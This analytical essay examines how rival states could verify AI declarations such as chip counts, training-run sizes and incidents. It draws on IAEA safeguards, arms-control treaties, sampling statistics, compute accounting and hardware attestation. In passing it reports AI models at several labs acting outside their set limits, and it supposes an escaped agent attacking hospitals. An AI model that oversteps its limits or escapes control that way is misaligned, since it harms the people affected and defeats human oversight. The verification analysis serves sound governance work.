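Rivals have used the last of these arrangements before. Under several nuclear treaties, Washington and Moscow reported the number, type and location of their treaty-limited weapons, and each then checked the other's reports with satellites and its own on-site inspectors (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

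In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency called ABACC. It sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, and an international agency also verifies both countries. Two countries competing in AI could copy this arrangement without waiting for others to join.

### The nuclear model

The international agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let it verify that they are not using nuclear material to make them. The glossary of the IAEA (2022) describes a system in which three parties handle each figure:

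1. The operator of a plant measures the uranium or plutonium that arrives, leaves and remains, and keeps accounts of it.
2. A national authority runs the state's accounting system. It sets rules for measurement, carries out its own audits and inspections, and reports the accounts to the IAEA.
3. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and measure some of the material themselves. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it.

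The inspectors' measurements never match the operator's perfectly. The IAEA tests whether measurement error could explain the difference, and investigates further if not. It usually sends the state the results within 60 days of an inspection, and reports its conclusions about every state to its governing board once a year.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 500. According to its accounts, it should have 900 kilograms left, but the operator measures 899. The missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". Some of it may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error. If the combined uncertainty of the measurements is half a kilogram (one standard deviation), measurement error alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The IAEA would then want to know whether the plant had similar gaps in earlier years.

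The IAEA calculates this balance only for plants that handle material in bulk, such as powders and liquids. Fuel rods are separate objects, so an inspector can count them. AI chips can also be counted, and a missing chip needs an explanation. Computation is more like powder, because an assurer has to estimate it from speeds and running times and must expect a small gap even if the company is honest.

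If this system were copied for AI, no national office could keep the accounts that inspectors would verify, because American and European rules don't require companies to report how many chips they hold. Even with those reports, the office would have to check the companies' figures itself. If it only forwarded them, inspectors would have to find every careless mistake.

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to exchange AI declarations, have not accepted the full nuclear system either. They are nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty does not require them to open all their civilian plants to inspection. Each has a voluntary agreement under which it lists eligible facilities and the IAEA selects some of them to inspect. The IAEA tries only to detect whether anyone withdraws material from those facilities. Under a similar agreement on AI, inspectors might visit a few data centres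 without the rival country learning how many others there were.

### Two conclusions: declared material and all material

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and completeness of a state's declarations in its yearly conclusions. The narrower conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The broader conclusion is that *all* nuclear material did, which means that the IAEA also found no sign of undeclared material.

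Three objectives lie behind the broader conclusion, and each has a close equivalent in AI:

| What the IAEA tries to detect | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Declared material that someone has diverted | Declared chips that are no longer where the company said |
| Undeclared production at declared plants | Undeclared training runs on declared chips |
| Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Undeclared chips or data centres |

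Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on plants that states had declared. According to Baker, this system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The IAEA then developed an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and drew its first "broader conclusion" in 1999. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, though few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under it.

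The broader conclusion is still hard to reach. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement, covering all their peaceful nuclear material, and an additional protocol. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61. More recently, the European Union also put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75 and said the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others.

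The IAEA struggles to reach even the narrower conclusion for some states. States with very little nuclear material could once sign a protocol that suspended both their duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. Where the original version of this protocol still applies, the IAEA warns that its ability to draw a credible conclusion is "significantly affected". A rival should therefore check what an agreement allows inspectors to do before relying on it.

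Access can also end suddenly. The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when military attacks began on 13 June 2025, and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). A year later, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted that the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material at key facilities that Iran had previously declared. The IAEA had verified much of this material before the attacks, but it did not keep repeating the old result. An AI inspectorate that lost access to a data centre would also have to stop repeating its old result, and sooner, because companies replace and move chips quickly.

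For the invented company, the narrower conclusion would be that the 100,000 declared chips were present and used as declared. The broader conclusion would be that the company had no other chips and had trained no larger model. A vouching government that had established only the narrower conclusion should say so, because many readers would take "verified" to mean both.

### How many racks to count

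Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a random sample. The IAEA works out the size of the sample with this formula, rounding the result up:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of wrongly declared items that the inspectors want to detect, and b is the chance they accept of missing all of them. If they check n of the N items at random, each wrong item has a 1 − n/N chance of being missed. The chance of missing all d is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

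Suppose 50 of the invented company's 1,000 racks are wrongly declared and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing them all:

1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) ≈ 58.2, so they must check 59 racks.

Fewer wrong racks are much harder to find:

| Wrongly declared racks | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 59 | 88 |
| 10 | 259 | 370 |
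| 1 | 950 | 990 |

The inspectors don't know how many racks are wrong, so they have to start from the smallest discrepancy that would matter. The IAEA divides the amount of nuclear material it wants to detect by the average amount in each item. If the two states agree that a discrepancy of 5,000 chips would be material, and each rack holds 100, then d is 50 and 59 checks are enough. If 1,000 chips would be material, d falls to 10 and the inspectors need 259 checks. The states should therefore settle what counts as material before they argue about the number of inspectors.

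The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a wrong rack when they see one. The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of defect, depending on whether an item is missing all or most of its material, part of it, or only a little. An inspector can spot an empty rack at a glance, but has to count the chips to notice that ten are missing. To detect chips of a faster model than the company declared, the inspector has to read serial numbers or run a short speed test. The IAEA divides its sample among methods of different precision, using the slowest ones on only some of the items.

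An empty rack may mean that the company has fewer chips than it reported, or that it has moved them to another building, which would worry a rival much more. Inspectors therefore need to know that nobody moves chips between racks, or out of the building, during the count. They can use seals and cameras to check this. Seals also shorten later visits, because inspectors need not recount racks that have stayed sealed.

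If the inspectors check 59 racks and find nothing wrong, they can report that they would probably have found a problem affecting 50 racks. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the declaration is correct, because they would usually also find nothing wrong if only 10 racks were wrong.

### Chips outside the declared racks

The formula covers only the N items on the list, so no number of rack checks will find a data centre that the company left out of its declaration.

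The IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear sites by analysing its own limited information and receiving tips from national intelligence agencies. It also wipes surfaces with clean cloths and tests the cloths for particles that can reveal past work with nuclear material. Computation leaves no such residue, so inspectors who arrived after an undeclared training run would depend on records, witnesses and the chips.

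*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used open sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also found the buildings that house 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The invented company's declared site needs about 140 megawatts. With satellite coverage, an assurer could be fairly confident that the company had no undeclared site that large, but much less confident that it had none a fiftieth of that size.

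Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and their memory. If inspectors knew how many chips the factories had shipped, and to whom, they could compare that total with the number declared. The method works best for new chips. For chips that companies bought before tracking began, inspectors would first need a starting count, which would depend partly on declarations.

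### AI Assurance Levels 3 and 4

In Brundage and colleagues' scale for audits of AI companies, the two upper levels replace a visit with continuous monitoring.

| | Level 3 ("high assurance") | Level 4 ("very high assurance") |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Every model, all training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine any system or decision | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice inspections of buildings |
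| Methods | Automated monitoring of models and chip use, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Checks on the hardware itself, including taking sample chips apart, and rewards for staff who report unaccounted-for computing power |
| Auditors | Several accredited firms that the company does not pay | Several separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |
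| Can detect | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs if the accounting of chip use is good enough | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Still assumes | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has found a completely new way to defeat the system |

At level 3, an auditor could state that the invented company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. This would largely confirm that the declared run was the largest. But the auditors could all come from one country and work under its laws. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high. They designed level 4 partly for agreements between the United States and China, and suggest that it may need auditors from several jurisdictions. A rival state may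 value this independence from the vouching government as much as level 4's better equipment.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They called both dates uncertain. Anthropic has started giving METR access similar to an employee's, which is a step toward these levels. Level 3 would require several auditors to have such access for years, together with a reliable account of how the company used its chips.

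Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that either level could cost several million dollars a year. Even $10 million would be 0.25% of what the invented company's chips cost.

### What the technical methods could confirm

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the methods in eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice inspections, four include checks built into the chips, and only three include re-running part of a company's declared work. For example, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes all of these methods except re-running.

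The methods differ in which figure they could confirm and how close they are to use:

| Method | Figure it could confirm | Readiness | Trials and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number of chips at declared sites | Possible now, given access | Decades of nuclear and chemical inspections |
| Compute accounting | Absence of other large training runs on declared chips | A register could start now, but the tools to verify it need more research | Much of the equipment still unbuilt or untested in 2025 |
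| Re-running part of a training run | Size of the declared run | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust | Methods still under research in 2025 |
| Hardware attestation | Identity, location and use of chips | Basic security features are common, but may not withstand a determined state | Needs far more security testing |
| Testing a model in a secure enclave | Score on a dangerous-capability test | Simple versions are available | One trial on small systems |

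The judgements on readiness come mainly from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), who wrote that most methods needed years of research, and from Baker and colleagues (2025).

**Compute accounting** starts from a register of chip-days, which a documentary reviewer might also request. Here, however, the assurer verifies the entries and then calculates whether the remaining chip time would have been enough for a violation.

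Suppose the two states agree that companies must declare every run above 10^26 operations. At the declared speed, one of the invented company's chips performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so such a run would take about 2.9 million chip-days. The company has 36.5 million chip-days in the year. Verifying 34 million of them would leave 2.5 million, too few for an undeclared run, but verifying only 33 million would leave 3.5 million, which is enough.

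This margin depends on how fast the chips could have run. If they ran at 60% of their peak speed instead of the declared 40%, the remaining 2.5 million chip-days would allow 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the assurer would need to verify more of the year. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed among the open research problems.

To verify the register, an assurer could install power meters and devices that record the data passing between chips. The hardest entry to verify would be the 25 million chip-days that the invented company attributes mainly to serving its customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simple check. Groups of chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model together, but each group needs very little outside data to answer customers' questions. The company could therefore divide its customer-serving chips into groups of perhaps 128, with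 fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

**Re-running part of a training run** tests the declared figure directly. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model and signs a hash of each one. The assurer later picks some stretches of the training at random, repeats each one from its starting snapshot, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If they match, the company probably did the work it declared for that stretch. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the company and the assurer must agree on a tolerance.

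The sampling formula applies here too. If the company saved 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots, the assurer would have to repeat 59 of the stretches of training between them for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 5% of the stretches. The declared run took 9 million chip-days, so repeating 59 stretches would take 531,000 chip-days, or about a year and a half on a trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips. With 10,000 snapshots, the assurer would need to repeat 60 much shorter stretches, which would take the same cluster 54 days, but the company would have to store ten times as many snapshots, each containing the whole model.

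To confirm that this was also the company's largest run, the assurer would need compute accounting as well.

**Hardware attestation** uses the chip as a source of evidence. Each chip contains a secret key that it uses to sign statements about itself, such as which software it started with. An assurer can check the signature from anywhere. The chip can also help establish its location by replying to servers in known places. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of a server's request cannot be more than about 200 kilometres from that server.

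If every chip had this feature, inspectors could confirm that the 100,000 chips existed and roughly where they were, without entering the building. The evidence depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. They see promise in a separate tamper-resistant processor that monitors the AI chip, and estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

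Attestation also covers only the chips that respond. A chip that never responds could be broken, switched off or in an undeclared building.

### Evidence from people

None of these devices can establish that the company had no serious incident. An assurer with continuous access could read incident logs as staff write them, and could record the connections the company's AI agents make to outside systems. In the Medicare case, such a record might have shown an agent contacting the portal, but someone would still have had to notice that the agent was doing something wrong.

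Employees may notice if the company's signed figure is wrong. Three of the six verification "layers" that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could introduce these layers with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. An employee who knows about an incident may stay silent out of loyalty to the company or fear of losing their job.

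*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and several would also suit incidents. One is to require signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions. This is better than one officer's signature because a false figure would require all five to be mistaken or willing to lie. Another is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A third is to keep inspectors at the company full-time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

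Even with all this, an assurer would probably have to narrow the statement to one that evidence could support, such as "The company's monitoring, which we tested, recorded no unauthorised access to outside systems."

### The cost in secrets

The methods that give the strongest evidence also reveal the most about the company. A chip count reveals where its data centres are and how large they are, though Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Compute accounting reveals when the company trained its models and how heavily customers used its services, from which a competitor could learn a lot about its plans. To re-run part of a training run, an assurer needs the model, the code and the data, which the company most wants to protect and a rival state would also like to have.

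The simplest protection is to let a few people see the material and publish only their conclusion. IAEA rules bar staff from disclosing what they learn. In mergers, separate "clean teams" examine sensitive records and take no part in decisions where the knowledge could create a conflict of interest. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only findings that bear on compliance. The assurer would then have to be sure that the system was competent and that nobody had manipulated it. Export controls may also be an obstacle, since they can forbid foreign nationals to see certain information even if the company agrees.

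A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, also offers technical protection. The company loads its model, the assurer loads the test, and only code that both have approved can run. Neither can see what the other has loaded, and both receive the agreed result. This also protects the assurer, because a company cannot train its model to pass a test it never sees. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trial used only small systems not in commercial use. It showed that the method can work, but not that it would work for a frontier model or keep out a foreign intelligence service.

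The assurer must also be sure that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses. A hash can help if the assurer can compare the tested model's hash with that of the model running in the data centre, but it would not make the test better at finding dangerous abilities.

Two rival states would find it harder to trust the same hardware than a company and its own country's testing institute would. The secure enclaves in that trial are part of an American company's chips, which Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust. American inspectors would have just as little reason to trust a Chinese design. Baker and colleagues therefore propose building small computing clusters that both sides can inspect and physically guard. Analysts could re-run training or process sensitive records there and release only the results. The two states would need to agree on who supplies the chips,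 where the cluster is located and who holds the keys before the first company handed over a model.

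## Which level of assurance a rival state needs

A regulator and a rival state can read the same audit report and reasonably come to different conclusions. The regulator worries that the company is mistaken or lying, while the rival must also consider that the government vouching for the company is lying, perhaps with the company's help. A government might understate how many chips its companies have to hide a lead, or overstate the number to look too strong to challenge. It might also conceal an incident to avoid having to explain it to other governments. An audit opinion that satisfies an American regulator may therefore do little to convince an analyst in Beijing, and the same is probably true of a Chinese government certificate in Washington.

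### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, can put rough numbers on the problem. Suppose the rival's analysts start out 50% confident that a declared figure is true. An assurer then checks it. True figures always pass, and the check catches a false one with probability d. If the assurer reports no problem, the analysts' belief should be:

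0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1 ÷ (2 − d)

The last column below is for a rival that expects the vouching government to turn half of all bad findings into clean reports.

| Kind of check | Chance of catching a false figure | Belief after a clean report | Belief if the government suppresses half of bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Documentary review | 10% | 53% | 51% |
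| Limited assurance | 30% | 59% | 54% |
| Independently verified attestation | 90% | 91% | 65% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often each kind of check would catch a false AI figure, and the rate would differ between a careless error and a planned deception.

If the government suppresses half of its bad findings, a check that catches 90% of false figures reveals a false figure to the rival only 45% of the time. A deeper check would hardly help, because even a perfect one would raise the rival's confidence in the figure to only 67%. A clean report from the rival's own inspectors would raise it to 71%, even if they caught just 60% of false figures, because the vouching government could not rewrite their report.

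A government could suppress a finding by pressing the audit firm to soften its report, or by quietly hiring another firm. The two states could make this harder by having the firm send its report to both governments on a fixed date. The vouching government might still be able to stop the report, but the rival would notice that it was missing.

How confident a rival state needs to be in a declared figure depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let L be the loss from trusting a false figure and C the loss from rejecting a true one. The rival should trust the figure if its confidence that the figure is true exceeds L ÷ (L + C). If the two losses are equal, any confidence above 50% is enough. If L is nine times C, confidence must exceed 90%, which requires a check that catches at least 89% of false figures. If L is 99 times C, the check must catch 99%.

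The rival's initial confidence matters too. If it were only 20%, a clean report from the 90% check would raise it to just 71%.

### Verifying first or talking first

Brundage and colleagues think that high-stakes agreements between rivals may need level 4 of their scale, because a very sceptical party, one that expects the company to take any chance to cheat, would not rely even on level 3. Brundage and colleagues drew on the literature about verifying arms control because auditors have no established notion of "very high assurance".

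Advocates of confidence-building measures would start with much less assurance. Lim and Kok (2026) interviewed researchers about an American proposal for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that such a system does not require strategic trust beforehand, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought the system was easily within reach, but wondered how effectively the two sides would use it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* similarly argues for modest talks now, as a foundation for more serious coordination when the dangers become harder to ignore.

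Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Countries would begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only after that a global alert system.

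The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters have different uses in mind. A state that receives an alert is asked to look into something, while a state in an agreement to limit training might be asked to hold back its own AI industry based on the other side's figures. Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels of assurance where an audit error would do less harm, and they deliberately don't specify which level suits which case.

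### When an unchecked message can be believed

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows a fact sends a message about it, and a receiver decides what to do. They found that cheap talk can still carry information if the sender and receiver want similar outcomes, but the message has to be vague, and it must get vaguer as their interests move apart.

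Suppose a country has somewhere between zero and 1 million AI chips, and its rival considers every number in that range equally likely. Whatever the true number, the government wants the rival to believe it is 100,000 lower. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the government would understate it. But it can believe the government's choice between two messages, "fewer than 700,000" and "more than 700,000".

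If the rival hears "fewer", it assumes the middle of the lower range, 350,000 chips, and if it hears "more", it assumes the middle of the upper range, 850,000. Suppose the government has 800,000 chips and wants the rival to believe it has 700,000. Because 700,000 is closer to 850,000 than to 350,000, the government does best by truthfully saying "more". Telling the truth is also its best choice for every other true number, so the rival can believe the message. But if the government wanted the rival's estimate to be 250,000 or more below the truth, no such message would be credible.

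This supports the case for modest exchanges when the two states' interests largely coincide, as they do for many incidents. American and Chinese developers have both had models act outside the limits set for them. The German Marshall Fund lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer of 2026, and one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Neither government gains if a runaway agent from one country damages the other and the victim mistakes the damage for an attack.

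The model gives no such support to unchecked figures about compliance with a limit. A state that has broken the limit wants its rival to believe it has complied, so it would send the same message as a state that has. Repeating these messages every year may make officials more comfortable with one another, but it doesn't make the messages better evidence.

Few real declarations are both free of consequences and impossible to check. A false one may lead to a fine for the company, or to a public scandal if a whistleblower comes forward. The more serious the consequences of lying and the easier a declaration is to check, the more precise it can be and still deserve belief.

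### Transparency against security

Deep checking can reassure a rival state, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that it usually carries a security risk for the state that submits to it. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the inspected state. If the least monitoring that one side will accept is more than the other can tolerate, they will not reach an agreement, even though both might prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman present evidence of this trade-off from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

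A state can have good reason to fear inspection. Iraq complained that UN weapons inspectors were helping the United States spy on its leaders, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

China would take a risk by handing over a complete list of its chips and data centres, because the list could show American officials how chips get past their export controls. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again in the same week that President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American companies would probably worry more about revealing their training methods. Lim and Kok report that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by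 collecting their output, an accusation China called groundless.

AI also makes the trade-off worse than it was for missiles. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology make agreements difficult. If inspectors can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, they need to see more. If it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces, whatever they see reveals more sensitive information. AI has both features. The same chip can switch from answering customers' questions to running military simulations, and nobody looking at the rack would see a difference.

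A rival state that demanded level 4 for every figure might well receive none, because full access and short-notice inspections may be more than either government would tolerate. It would do better to reserve level 4 for the few figures that could seriously hurt it if they were false, and to prefer methods that reveal little besides the answer.

### Four purposes and the levels they need

The levels in this table are judgements about the least checking that would serve each purpose. More would always be welcome to the recipient.

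| Purpose of the figure | Lowest level likely to be enough | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Pass-through reporting | Delivery within hours, details it can check itself, and later corrections |
| General orientation | Documentary review | Shared definitions, and broad ranges where interests conflict |
| Showing that a threshold was not crossed | Limited assurance if the margin is wide, independently verified attestation if it is narrow | Some protection against undeclared chips |
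| Compliance with a binding limit | Independently verified attestation | An assurer the vouching government cannot control, and continuous monitoring |

A warning can lose its value within hours. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company is breaking into Chinese hospitals, the hospitals can't wait several weeks for an audit. Acting on a false warning is also fairly cheap. Suppose that disconnecting the threatened systems costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the warning is true. Disconnecting them is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1%. A 50% chance is already far above that threshold, so a government would waste time by holding the warning back until an assurer had raised the chance to 91%.

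The recipient can check much of the warning itself. If the message lists the machines under attack and the internet addresses the agent is using, the hospitals' network staff can search their logs within minutes.

The victim state should be much more suspicious of the sender's explanation than of its warning. A state that had ordered the attack would have every reason to blame a runaway agent, and the hospitals' logs would not disprove that story. The two governments should therefore separate the warning, which can go out unchecked, from the claim that nobody ordered the attack. That claim is as hard to believe as any statement about compliance, and checking it would require a later investigation in which somebody the victim trusts could see the agent's instructions and records.

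Governments made a similar choice about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union did not announce the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that could affect other countries, and to send more information as it becomes available.

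For general orientation, the rival wants to know roughly how large the other country's AI industry is, which companies matter and how they test their models. Its officials will use the answers for planning and combine them with many other sources, so an error of 10% or 20% rarely changes a decision. Documentary review is a sensible minimum because it can remove the worst clerical mistakes, such as counting rented chips twice. A government with a motive to distort the number slightly could declare a range instead, such as 500,000 to 1 million chips, which is easier to believe than an exact total and reveals less.

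Showing that a company has stayed below a threshold is more demanding, but sometimes less so than it looks. Suppose the two states agree to consult each other before any company uses more than 4 × 10^27 operations to train a model within a year. Even if the invented company's 100,000 chips ran at their peak speed all year, which no real training run achieves, they could perform only:

100,000 × 10^15 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^27 operations

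The declared chips cannot reach the threshold, so nobody needs to examine the training logs. A limited check of the chip count would be enough for the declared site.

The company could still have undeclared chips. At 60% of peak speed, it would need about 211,000 chips working all year to reach the threshold, so it would have to conceal 111,000, more than it declared. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the concealed chips would draw about 155 megawatts. Satellites would very probably detect a single site of that size. To stay below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites detect reliably, the company would have to spread the chips over at least 16 sites, and linking them for one training run would be difficult. It could also rent chips abroad, so the assurer should ask about rentals and look for large payments to cloud providers.

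This reasoning fails when the margin is narrow. If the threshold were 3.3 × 10^26 operations and the company declared a run of 3.1 × 10^26, a utilisation of 43% instead of 40% would put the run over the threshold. The rival would then need someone to verify the run itself and account for the rest of the chips' time.

A binding limit calls for the deepest checks because the state receiving the figures gives something up in return. If it has told its own companies to stop at 5 × 10^26 operations and the other side declares a false figure, it could lose a technological lead that it can't easily recover. The declaring government and the company are also most tempted to cheat under a binding limit, so the assurer must be independent of both.

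The speed of verification also matters for limits. Running at 60% of peak speed, the invented company's chips could pass 5 × 10^26 operations in about 97 days. An inspectorate that reported once a year might discover the violation long after the company had put the model to use. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, considered verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. That standard is more practical than certainty, and it allows small violations to go undetected.

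Until checks like those at level 4 exist, two rivals would be unwise to sign a limit that only such checks could verify. They could instead limit something easier to see, such as the size of data centres.

### How a rival's own intelligence helps

American and Soviet negotiators made much the same choice in the SALT talks of the 1970s. They limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines, but not missiles in a warehouse. No inspectors visited either country under these agreements. Each side relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other remote sensors.

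For years the Soviet delegation would not even supply figures for its own forces, and the two sides negotiated with American estimates. That changed with the SALT II treaty of 1979, which came with an agreed database. As of 18 June 1979, the two governments declared:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
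| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov reportedly remarked that the exchange had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

No outside assurer had examined these government figures, but they were still useful because the recipient could compare them with its satellite photographs, which the vouching government could not influence. If satellites would expose a false launcher count nine times out of ten, the recipient should be 91% confident in an unchecked figure that the photographs don't contradict, the same as after an independent check that nobody suppresses.

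The declaration also makes the photographs more useful. An analyst who sees a silo under construction does not know how the other side classifies it or whether it belongs in the total. An official number gives the analyst a specific claim to challenge. However, a challenge may reveal what the satellites can see, so a rival might let a small discrepancy pass to protect a source.

Satellites could not see whether a missile carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, and its silo might look like any other. The two sides therefore agreed in the treaty that if they had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. They also promised not to hinder verification through deliberate concealment. The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Both governments said they would respect its limits, but the United States abandoned them in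 1986.

A rule of this kind could work for AI. Two states might agree to count every data centre with a power supply above 10 megawatts as if it were full of AI chips, unless its owner let an inspector confirm otherwise. The total would be too high, but the rival could check it from outside, and companies with ordinary data centres would have a reason to let inspectors in.

START, signed in 1991, went much further. The two sides exchanged the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their strategic weapons, updated the data every six months and notified each other of many changes in between. Inspectors could then visit declared bases, knowing from the data what they should find there, and their checks made the figures more reliable. This suggests that two governments should start with AI declarations that the other side can partly check from a distance, and add inspections once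 they have settled their definitions and corrected the early mistakes.

The progress can also be reversed. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor treaty, in February 2023. The United States could still count Russian silos by satellite, but it lost the regular data and inspections that had helped it establish how many warheads the missiles carried.

Similarly, intelligence from satellites, sales records and customs data can help to estimate how many AI chips a country has, but not what the chips are computing. Suppose that a rival's intelligence would expose a false chip figure 60% of the time. If it found nothing wrong, the rival's belief in an unchecked figure would rise from 50% to 71%. If the figure also passed a limited check that independently caught 30% of false figures, belief would rise to 78%. Intelligence might catch only one in ten false claims of "no serious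 incident", unless the incident happened on the rival's own networks.

Smaller countries have fewer satellites and fewer sources inside foreign companies than the United States or China, so they would need deeper assurance for the same purpose.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Lim and Kok report that the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, according to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first dialogue had taken place. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is".

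Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments published a few sentences on AI in their summaries. The official Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House text, which ChinaTechNews quotes, is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

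Neither passage mentions checking, defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or gives companies a role. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by 17 November the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

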